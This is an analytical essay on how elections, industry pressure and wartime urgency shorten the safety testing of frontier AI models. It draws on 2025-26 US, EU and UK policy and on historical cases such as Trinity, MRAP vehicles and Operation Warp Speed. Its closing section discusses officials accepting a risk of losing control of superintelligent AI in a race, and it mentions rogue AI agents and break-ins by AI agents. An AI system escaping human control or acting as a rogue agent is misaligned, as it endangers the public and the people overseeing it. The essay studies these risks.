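William Nordhaus gave the classic account of electoral short-sightedness in *The Political Business Cycle* (1975). In his model, voters judge a government by unemployment and inflation, and they remember recent months best. They see lower unemployment at once, but the inflation it causes builds slowly. A government that cares only about votes therefore tolerates unemployment early in its term and stimulates the economy before the election, with inflation following afterwards. Nordhaus compared unemployment with election dates in nine countries from 1947 to 1972. The pattern was strong in the United States, West Germany and New Zealand, faint in France and Sweden, and implausible in the other four.

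Later economists objected that voters who understand the trick would stop rewarding it. Brender and Drazen (2005) found that governments do run larger deficits in election years, but mainly in new democracies, where voters have seen fewer elections.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared county results from US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. They found that the president's party gained votes where the government spent more on relief, but they found no such gain from spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage, yet the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only about $200 million on preparedness.

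Preparedness spending is spread in small sums over many counties, which makes any electoral reward hard to detect, so the failure to find one is weaker evidence than the effect found for relief. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) show that voters could reward relief but not preparedness without being short-sighted. Voters can see that a flooded town needs help, but they can't easily tell whether a new flood wall is necessary or a favour to a builder. Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011) found that voters' gratitude can last beyond one election. After the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood, its main party gained about seven percentage points in the affected areas, and about a quarter of that gain remained at the next election three years later.

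If Gailmard and Patty are right, officials could earn more credit for AI testing by publishing the results, which would give voters some way to tell useful delays from pointless ones.

### Pressing for speed, or setting no rule

Officials can shorten testing by pressing companies to hurry, for instance by treating a launch as part of a national race. They can also set no rule, which leaves companies to decide how long to test while under commercial pressure. The lack of a rule is harder to trace to elections than direct pressure is, because it can have many causes.

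One reason is that laws take a long time compared with political terms and product cycles. The right-hand column below assumes a developer releases a model every seven weeks, as OpenAI and Anthropic recently have.

| Period | Length | Releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Term of a US House member | 2 years | 15 |
| Term of a US president | 4 years | 30 |
| Term of the European Parliament, or the longest British one | 5 years | 37 |
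| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 1 year | 7 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from introduction to taking effect | 1 year 10 months | 14 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to the original date for most high-risk duties | 5 years 3 months | 39 |
| The same, after postponement | 6 years 7 months | 49 |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks even the policies now under discussion are at least a year behind. The forecast is his own, and he runs a company that sells the technology, but the count of releases in the table doesn't depend on it.

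Amodei also gives a reason for the delay that has little to do with elections. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the dangers would take, so a testing law might have required the wrong tests. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now wants compulsory testing by qualified third parties for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and wants the government to have the power to block a release.

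California's SB 53 shows that a law can take effect within a single term. But it is a disclosure law and doesn't set how long a company must test.

### An executive order that lasted fifteen months

A US president can act faster than Congress by issuing an executive order. Joe Biden issued one on AI in October 2023, and his White House said that safe AI required "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, but it set no minimum testing time.

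Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois. A second order that week, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, described such policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". The Republican platform had promised the repeal during the 2024 campaign, so the election led to the repeal. But Trump acted at the start of a four-year term, when an upcoming election should have mattered least.

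The repeal of Biden's order probably did little to shorten test windows, which shrank most between spring and autumn 2024, while the order was still in force. The repeal may have had a slower effect on how companies plan, because a developer that expects the next president to cancel a rule has little reason to change its launch schedule to fit it.

### From 90 days to 30

By spring 2026, AI models had become good enough at hacking that the Trump administration prepared its own executive order. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the event. The unsigned draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reprints in full, would have let companies voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before wider release. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* describes this as time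 for the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies to test the models.

Trump signed the order on 2 June with the period cut to 30 days. According to the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, senior aides had persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, and little else of substance changed. The section on frontier models is indeed almost word for word the same in both versions, except for the number of days and the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials consulted.

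The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets a maximum of 30 days for government access to a model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", who may get it before the public does. Many reports instead describe the 30 days as running up to public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days after the government first receives a model, though a company that gave the government only three days' access would also be within the framework. The order covers only models whose hacking ability passes a threshold set by the NSA's director, and it rules out any compulsory licence.

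Even the shorter period of 30 days could lengthen testing if companies used all of it, since few outside evaluators have had a model for that long. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for it. If a company releases a model every seven weeks, 30 days is about three fifths of the gap between releases. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Ninety days is nearly twice the gap, so the government would usually have had two of a company's models at once. Fortune (2026) suggests that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry.

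The reported reasons for the cut have more to do with industry and China than with elections. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, took the companies' concerns to Trump the night before the planned signing. Sacks argued that reviews could slow innovation, help China and eventually become compulsory. Trump then told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The two influences are hard to separate because the industry's case was partly about China. Another explanation in circulation was that the chief executives Trump wanted at the ceremony couldn't come.

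Pressure from voters seems to have favored signing. Fortune's report on the cancelled signing describes Trump's plans for AI as conflicting with public fears about jobs and electricity bills. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to sign. The midterm elections were five months away, and this part of his coalition wanted more government oversight of AI.

### A confidential framework and a voluntary accord

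The order gave officials 60 days to design the testing framework, and they finished it by the beginning of August, but the White House has not published it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether a company took part. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive", but he was not required to say how many days it took.

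A columnist at Semafor partly defends the secrecy. He argues that nobody yet has a reliable way to certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real use is to give the government an early look at what is coming, including hacking tools it would rather keep private. This is a good reason to keep the test questions confidential, but the government could publish how many days each model spent in review without revealing any hacking technique. Voters would then know whether the 30-day period had any practical effect.

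On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI) signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

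CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December they are to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. None of the published commitments sets a minimum time for testing. An auditor could check whether a company kept to its own testing schedule, but that schedule might allow only a week.

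Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterms, and every deadline falls after them. A short-sighted politician would choose this timing because it puts off the work until after the vote. But companies need a few months to hire auditors, so the deadlines might have fallen after the midterms anyway. The accord also followed a summer of AI break-ins and Amodei's call to slow down, so Trump might have wanted it even in a year without elections.

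The accord may have some force even though it is voluntary. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and state attorneys general. An investigator could question a company that promises outside audits and then skips them.

The administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents. It began work in October, two and a half weeks before the vote, with a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the clock started then, it runs out in mid-February.

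### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 1 December they had at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Many of the winners had campaigned against the AI industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes how Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents.

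Some Republicans changed position before the vote, and others did so afterwards. Greg Abbott, the Texas governor whom Hinojosa beat, had urged state regulators to stop issuing new permits in the data-centre dispute. *Trump's adamant AI stance* (Leubsdorf, 2026) discusses this reversal in the context of his tight race. After the vote, Senator Josh Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to support a national moratorium on data centres (The Week, *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*). Miller and Morris, in *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون*, report that Republican members of Congress are under pressure to join Democrats in getting tougher on AI to avoid further losses in 2028.

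Trump has not changed his position. After the vote, he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. He had already promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The Constitution bars him from a third term, so he has less to fear from voters than his party does.

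It is unclear how much the midterm result reflected concern about AI safety. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two. Huddleston and Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, treat the AI questions on local ballots separately from the election's effect on policy debates. Those local votes were mostly about buildings, with 43 cities voting to restrict data centres. Concern about electricity prices does not imply support for longer tests of a model's ability to design a virus. The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026) also lists inflation and the war in Iran among voters' concerns.

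Polls that ask about safety more directly do show support. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites a finding that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Respondents can agree with that in a poll without giving anything up. Wiblin, who wants stronger rules, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the voters' backlash.

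Groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate spent money on the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, an Anthropic-backed group that wants stricter regulation, spent over $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of its candidates ran in safe seats, so the two success rates are weak evidence of what voters think. Some winners also disagree with their backers. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, benefited from over $2 million of Leading the Future's advertising and then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

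The new majority can start investigations alone but cannot easily pass laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Bills not passed in this Congress lapse in January, and House members face voters again 22 months later. At the present rate, there will be about 14 more releases before that election.

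Of the many proposals in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the most relevant is the FRONTIER Act, introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would require independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. The paper doesn't describe any of the bills as setting a minimum number of days for testing. Obernolte's Democratic co-author is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without him, and Lau and colleagues report that her version would add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Without its Republican sponsor, the bill would be stricter but harder to pass.

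Congressional hearings could affect testing sooner. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to examine how companies test models before release, decide what the models are used for, and monitor them afterwards. Congress doesn't need the president's signature to demand documents, including records showing when testers received each model. Executives who expect to explain a three-day test window under oath have a reason to give testers more time.

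### Postponement in Europe and no bill in Britain

The European Union has postponed part of its comprehensive AI law, the AI Act. The Act requires testing, documentation and oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most of these requirements were to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

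Industry pressure explains the delay better than elections do. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies publicly asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. The next European Parliament election is in 2029, so both new dates fall within the current term, and members who wanted to push the costs past their own re-election would have picked a later year. Fear of falling behind the United States and China also featured in the debate, though mostly as an argument about Europe's economy. The delay has little effect on frontier models, because the separate rules for general-purpose models stayed in place, as did the code of practice, with its suggested 20 business days for most tests.

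Britain has no frontier AI law to postpone. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no such bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one. The electoral calendar is again a weak explanation for the delay, since Labour had a large majority and up to five years before the next election. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. The hope of attracting investment from AI companies may also have mattered. Rivalry with China contributed at most indirectly, through its effect on US policy.

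Britain has nevertheless kept funding AISI, which tests models that most voters have never heard of. So governments do sometimes fund prevention that wins few votes, at least when it is cheap and offends nobody. A law that let AISI delay a launch would do much more damage to the government's relations with the companies it wants to attract.

### After an accident

Once voters have seen what can go wrong, they can also make officials demand more testing. American drug law changed this way in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble. That July, newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data. Congress unanimously passed a stronger version of Kefauver's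 bill, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than four weeks before the midterm elections. Companies have since had to prove that a drug works before selling it.

Given Healy and Malhotra's findings, it is surprising that Kelsey became famous for a delay. Americans could see the harm she had prevented because it had happened in other countries. Similarly, an accident with one company's model might win support for a government that had held back another company's model.

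Something similar but weaker happened with AI in 2026. The administration had begun by repealing Biden's order, but it signed one of its own in June, after the threat that new models posed to computer security became clear. It restricted the public release of several models, including GPT-5.6. In November, Giella linked renewed calls for kill switches to fears of rogue AI agents and to outages in email, air travel and banking, although the administration said the outages were unconnected. Government demands on developers grew as the election approached, the opposite of what we would expect if the government were simply short-sighted. But incidents also became more frequent in those months, so the approaching election may have had little effect.

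Public anger also tends to produce rules aimed at the most recent kind of accident. A summer of break-ins by AI agents has led to bills about off switches and incident reports, which would do little to give a virologist two more weeks to test a model before its release. The measures officials can take quickly, while voters are still paying attention, are mostly executive orders and voluntary promises, which the next president can drop on the first day in office.

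## War and the expectation of war

In the earlier worked example, only the government that expected war in eight weeks did best by not testing at all. Governments at war can have good reasons to focus on the near term. A state that loses may lose its territory or its independence, so the harm a hurried weapon might do in five years matters only if the state survives. A weapon that arrives after the deciding battle may also be useless, however thoroughly it was tested.

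Most governments that speak of an AI race have a rival they might fight one day, which is very different from already being at war.

### War now, war by a date, and rivalry without one

During a war, people may die every week that a useful system is still being tested. The share of its value lost with each week of testing depends on how much longer the war will last. If the system would be equally useful in every remaining week, each week of testing loses 1% of its value when the fighting will last another 100 weeks, and 5% when it will last another 20. Nobody knows in advance how long that will be, and commanders who expect a quick end have the most reason to hurry.

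If a government expects war by a particular date, waiting does little harm until that date is close, and any overrun in development shortens the time left for testing, as it does before a product launch. These dates are usually uncertain. In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had told China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade.

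A long rivalry with no expected date for war creates much less pressure to shorten testing. If the chance of war is 5% a year, each week of delay adds about a 0.1% chance that war starts before the system is ready. That is a fifth of what the investor who wants a 30% annual return loses from a week's delay. With the other guesses in the worked example unchanged, the best test time would be about 19 weeks. Rivalry shortens testing substantially only if officials believe that whoever gets a model first gains a permanent advantage, or if somebody sets a deadline.

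### Short horizons between states

A short horizon also makes it harder for rivals to agree to be careful. Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, point out that people often discount the immediate future far more steeply than a steady rate implies. Political scientists have mostly assumed that leaders discount at a steady rate, when they have considered the matter at all. Streich and Levy model the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats, with an extra penalty on everything that isn't immediate. They find that cooperation is harder than the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on the game suggests.

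A small example shows why. Suppose two governments agree to test military AI before using it. In each round a government gets 3 if both keep the agreement, 5 if it alone cheats, and 1 if both cheat. Any cheating ends the agreement for good, so a government that cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. Let δ be the weight of each round relative to the one before, and let β be the extra penalty on everything after the present. Keeping the agreement pays if:

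2βδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 1/(1 + β)

Without the extra penalty (β = 1), the agreement survives if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. If β is 0.5, each round has to count at least two thirds as much. The expectation of war probably lowers both β and the weight of each round relative to the one before, because the game may end soon and an emergency takes up leaders' attention.

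A short horizon can also make states more cooperative. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein argues that leaders who discount the future heavily tend to ignore a slow shift of power and cooperate with a rising rival for immediate gains. His cases include Bismarck's Germany and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War, according to Albert Wolf's review for the Modern War Institute, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*. By this argument, a president who worries about China's power in 2050 has more reason to race than one who thinks only about next year.

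Wolf objects that Edelstein does not explain how to measure a leader's horizon. Other researchers have used laboratory experiments or rough substitutes, such as the length of a leader's term. Without a measure, it is too easy to infer a short horizon from a hasty decision. Edelstein's cases also concern shifts of power over many years, so they are weak evidence of whether a leader would give up two weeks of testing.

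Dvir's (2021) dissertation on international conflict proposes that people with short time horizons also consider fewer and less varied options. An official with a short horizon might consider only whether to use an AI system everywhere or not at all, and overlook the option of giving it to one unit while testing continues.

### Trinity and the Potsdam conference

Trinity, the first nuclear test, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, during a war and shortly before a fixed diplomatic date. The scientists at Los Alamos had designed two bombs. One fired a piece of uranium into another. It was used on Hiroshima without a full-scale trial because its designers were confident in their component tests and enriched uranium was very scarce. The other bomb squeezed a plutonium core with explosives, and Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, writes that most of the scientists were never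 confident enough to use it in combat untested. If it failed over Japan, the enemy might recover the plutonium.

So the planners kept this test despite the war, and its planned date at first slipped from 4 July to between 13 and 23 July. History Weblog's *The Atomic Bomb Detonates* (2022) recounts that on 30 June the planners made 16 July the earliest date, although forecasters expected better weather on 18 and 19 July. President Truman was about to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, in Germany, and needed the result. The chosen date fell between the periods that Jack Hubbard, the test's chief meteorologist, had picked as best (18–21 July) and second best (12–14 July), according to CNM's *Testing the Bomb*.

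Truman had already stalled the Potsdam conference until mid-July in the hope that the scientists would have a result by then, according to the Nuclear Museum. Once the leaders were travelling to Germany, he could hardly move it again. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wrote in his memoir that he was "extremely anxious" to keep to the schedule, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb*. He expected a successful test to affect the ultimatum the Allies would send to Japan from Potsdam.

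The schedule left very little time to act on a bad result. On 14 July, two days before Trinity, the physicist Edward Creutz set off a copy of the bomb without its plutonium to see how evenly the explosives compressed the centre. The first reading suggested that Trinity would fail. Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, worked out that the measurements could not show whether the bomb would work. Repeating the test would have required another set of good explosive blocks, and there had not been enough for the first two sets. George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives work, had spent a night repairing faulty blocks with a dental drill.

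Planners of the Trinity test were late to protect people living nearby. They worried little about fallout at first and recognised it as a real danger to local towns only as the test approached, according to OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test*, a US Energy Department history. The National Security Archive writes that safety was not a top priority and that Groves agreed to radiation monitoring and an evacuation plan to avoid legal problems. About three weeks before the test, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, wrote that nobody outside the controlled area would be measurably exposed.

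He was wrong. Fallout was heavy beyond the site, and several ranch families whom the army's survey had missed received significant radiation exposure over the next two weeks. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, reported a potentially very dangerous band of dust almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended that any future test be held where nobody lived within at least 150 miles.

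It is hard to say how much of this the Potsdam date caused. The team waited about an hour and a half that morning for rain to pass, so the schedule had some flexibility. Two more days might have brought better weather, but the site would have been no larger, and the survey might still have missed those families. But the date clearly led the planners to accept a worse forecast for a test in which the weather determined where the fallout went.

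### Vehicles ordered before the tests were over

In February 2005, Marine Corps commanders asked for 1,169 vehicles that could protect their crews from roadside bombs, which caused about three quarters of American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Marine Corps chose armoured Humvees instead, and first ordered mine-resistant vehicles, known as MRAPs, 21 months after the request. The programme then moved quickly. The Pentagon approved production in February 2007, testing began in March, and by July 2009 manufacturers had built 16,204 vehicles at a cost of about $22.7 billion.

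GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008), an audit for Congress, describes how testing fitted into the programme's schedule. A senior navy official had ordered the programme to move as fast as possible without skipping any mandatory step. The Marine Corps gave contracts to nine firms and ordered four vehicles from each for a first round of tests. One firm could not deliver in time, and another's vehicles did not meet the minimum requirements. The firms that did well then received larger orders while harder tests continued.

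The programme tested blast protection early because that was the reason for buying the vehicles. Later phases added stronger blasts, 12,000 miles of driving per vehicle, and checks on decontamination after a chemical attack. Operational tests, in which soldiers and marines use a system as they would in combat, started in the last quarter of 2007. *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2009) reports that manufacturers had built 825 vehicles by the end of September 2007 and 9,946 by the end of June 2008, when the tests finished. Normal policy would have required the operational tests to finish before any soldier received a vehicle.

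The overlap had drawbacks. Driving tests found shortcomings in reliability, handling and safety in every manufacturer's vehicles, and correcting the designs could mean refitting thousands that the military already had. The government also ordered 110 vehicles from two firms and never sent them to the troops, though these were less than 1% of the 14,173 ordered by mid-2008. Sullivan, who directed the audit work, told Congress in 2009 that schedule and performance had been very good overall. The army's evaluators rated all the vehicles survivable and effective, with limitations including their size, weight and mobility.

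Starting production only after the operational tests would have delayed most of the vehicles by more than a year, and the soldiers would have spent that year in Humvees, which were already known to be dangerous. A developer or ministry deciding whether to replace a working AI model with a new one often has a safer fallback than the Humvees were.

The longest delay was in ordering mine-resistant vehicles, and testing did not cause that delay either. The watchdog group POGO published a Defense Department inspector general's finding that the department had known about the threat from mines and roadside bombs before 2003 but had not bought such vehicles. After commanders requested them, the Marine Corps took 21 months to place its first order. All the testing took about 15 months, but production continued during that time, so skipping the tests would have recovered almost none of the lost time.

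### Warp Speed and the two-month minimum

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, worked to a deadline similar to those of wartime, although the emergency was a pandemic. The government announced it on 15 May 2020 and aimed to have the first doses by January 2021. The fastest vaccine development until then, for mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years.

Much of the time saved came from running steps in parallel. Companies normally wait for trial results before they pay for large-scale production. Under Warp Speed they made doses while the trials were still running, and the government carried most of the financial risk. It agreed to pay up to $1.2 billion for at least 300 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which American regulators never authorised. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, but the government agreed to buy 100 million doses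 for $1.95 billion if the company's vaccine succeeded.

Pfizer's and Moderna's final-stage COVID-19 vaccine trials were full-sized, together enrolling more than 70,000 people. Both trials began on 27 July 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccines for emergency use about 20 weeks later, on 11 and 18 December.

The safety follow-up could not be shortened by running it alongside other work. In October the FDA told companies it wanted a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, meaning at least half the participants had to have been watched for that long. It reasoned that side effects of vaccines generally appear within six weeks. The requirement made authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November practically impossible. The White House had resisted the guidance, and Trump publicly called it a political attack, but the FDA kept it. Pfizer applied for authorisation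 on 20 November, once it had enough follow-up, and by then more than a thousand Americans a day were dying of Covid-19.

The FDA kept its two-month minimum despite both an emergency and an election. It had the legal power to refuse an application, and the companies wanted public confidence in their vaccines, so neither side had much reason to give way. A tester working at an AI developer's invitation has no such legal power.

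Two months of follow-up could not reveal every risk. In April 2021 American health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after monitoring after its release found six cases of a rare clotting disorder among about 6.8 million recipients. The disorder appeared in about one recipient per million, so the company's trial of some 44,000 people would probably have missed it even with another year of follow-up. The emergency also weakened one of the longer tests, because many people in the placebo groups took a real vaccine after authorisation and could no longer serve as a comparison.

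### When urgency removes a test

Urgency seems most likely to remove a test when a bad result would hurt someone other than the people in a hurry. Tests of whether the bomb exploded, the armour held and the vaccines prevented disease survived because the people in a hurry needed the results themselves. Urgency instead put pressure on the protection of ranchers who had no part in the decision at Trinity, and on handling and maintenance with the MRAPs.

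Overlapping the steps also costs money, because some of the vehicles or vaccine doses may never be used. Wartime governments will often pay for them anyway. An AI developer can similarly prepare a launch while testers are still working, at the risk of wasting the preparation. Unlike the Pentagon, which had nine manufacturers, the developer usually has only one flagship model ready, so a failed test delays the whole launch.

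Whether people can repair a fault afterwards also matters. The army could refit a vehicle that handled poorly, but nobody can undo an injection, so there is good reason to insist on the follow-up before millions of healthy people get the vaccine.

### A wartime clock in peacetime

In January 2026 the United States adopted a policy of treating military AI as if a war had begun. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda of 9 January, followed by a speech by Pete Hegseth on 12 January. Hegseth heads the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. In the strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) ordered its AI office to arrange with suppliers for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The department will make the ability to do this a primary criterion when it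 buys models.

The 30 days start at public release, so the deadline does not directly shorten a developer's own testing time. A company that tested for eight extra weeks before release would still have the full 30 days afterwards. The deadline does limit the time for the military's own checks, which have to share those days with security approval and installation. If approval and installation took three weeks, nine days would be left for testing. A four-week test would leave two days for everything else, unless the department had started before release, as the June executive order might allow.

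If a developer released a new model every seven weeks, a model that reached the troops on day 30 would have a successor only 19 days later, and the 30-day count would start again. The department's testers would face the same problem as outside evaluators, and would also have to check how each new model behaves inside military software that its developer may never have seen.

Hegseth also wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If he meant alignment in the AI safety sense, that a model's aims and behaviour match what people intend, he was accepting more risk of models misbehaving. But the memorandum doesn't define the word, and elsewhere uses "aligned" to describe policies that agree with one another, so he might have meant that offices should act before they all agree. The first reading seems more likely because the passage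 is about the risks of military AI.

The Department of War listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which its staff must eliminate "blockers", alongside data sharing, contracting and hiring. Staff must approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements unless they are set by statute, so tests that rest only on the department's own rules may be dropped.

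Progress reports also favour speed. The AI office must report each month how quickly projects deploy models and how long each cycle takes. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth said "Speed wins; speed dominates" and gave the office 30 days to define the measures. The memorandum sets no minimum test time and does not require a count of faults. A project leader who spends two more weeks testing will look worse in the next report, and the required figures will not show whether the testing was worth it.

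The strategy also contains a sensible idea, which is to put systems in users' hands, get feedback "within days not years" and update them often. For software that drafts routine documents, this may find more faults than a long laboratory test, at little risk. But the same memorandum covers a project to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike, where a fault may not be discovered until it kills someone.

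No public record shows how many days the department spent testing a frontier model before or after January 2026. The memorandum is strong evidence that the department's leaders wanted less delay from testing, but it does not show how much testing they cut or how often the department met the 30-day target.

### Fewer testers, and a dispute over use

The department had already reduced its independent testing staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that took the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46. The office oversees combat-like testing of major weapons and reports to Congress, and it had approved the MRAP test plan in 2007. Hegseth argued that some of its work was redundant and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

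Halving the central office left fewer people to approve plans, notice weak tests and tell Congress. It did not halve testing, because the separate test agencies of the army, navy and air force carry out most of the tests. If the smaller office reviews as many programmes as before, it must either give each one less attention or take longer. Less attention seems more likely, because Hegseth wanted to shorten the wait for weapons. Nobody has published figures on how the cut changed the number of days spent testing AI systems.

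A dispute with Anthropic followed in February 2026. The January memorandum had required officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days, by 8 July. Anthropic, which had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might expose the military to sabotage or spying. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

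The dispute concerned what the military could do with a model, and no public record shows that it changed how long any model was tested. Any effect on testing would be indirect. A supplier that tells the department a system is not ready for some use now has to consider that it might lose all its government business. The contract was worth only about one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The designation could have cost the company more, because other military contractors might also have stopped using Claude in their defence work.

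Replacing one supplier's model with another's also requires testing. If the department kept to its 30-day schedule while moving work from Claude to a rival model, its staff would have had to learn a new system's weaknesses in the time the memorandum allows for updating a familiar one.

### When security concerns delayed use

In January 2026 the US administration wanted soldiers to have the newest models within a month. In June its export restrictions, also motivated by security, took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Fable 5 had come out on 9 June, so it had been available for three weeks at most.

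The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because a government in a long rivalry wants its own forces to have a model early and the rival to get it late or never. Wide release helps only a little with the first aim and may defeat the second. The government also lost little by waiting, since no war was under way and it faced no pressing deadline. Anthropic and its customers bore most of the loss.

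An export restriction controls who can use a model but does not determine whether the model is dangerous. Taking a model offline gives testers more time only if somebody tests it while it is offline, and no public record shows how many days of testing, if any, the June restrictions added. The restrictions also came after release, when any developer of a similar model had already set its own test window. The episode shows that national security officials will sometimes accept delay, even for an American company's leading products.

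### How much risk officials might accept

The greatest worry about a military race is that officials would knowingly accept a large chance of losing control of an AI system. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a contest between the United States and China to build AI far more capable than people could lead both to lower their safety standards. Some expect such AI to give the first country to build it lasting dominance. An official who believes that may see a rival's victory as no better than losing control of the AI.

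Suppose such an official thinks that careful testing leaves a 50% chance that the rival wins and a 5% chance of losing control, and that skipping the tests would change these to 30% and 20%. Skipping them would then cut the chance of a rival victory by 20 points and raise the chance of losing control by 15. That looks worthwhile to anyone who considers the rival's victory more than three quarters as bad as a loss of control. The probabilities are invented, but the example illustrates how an official who fears the rival enough could accept a larger risk of losing control without being reckless or indifferent to the future.

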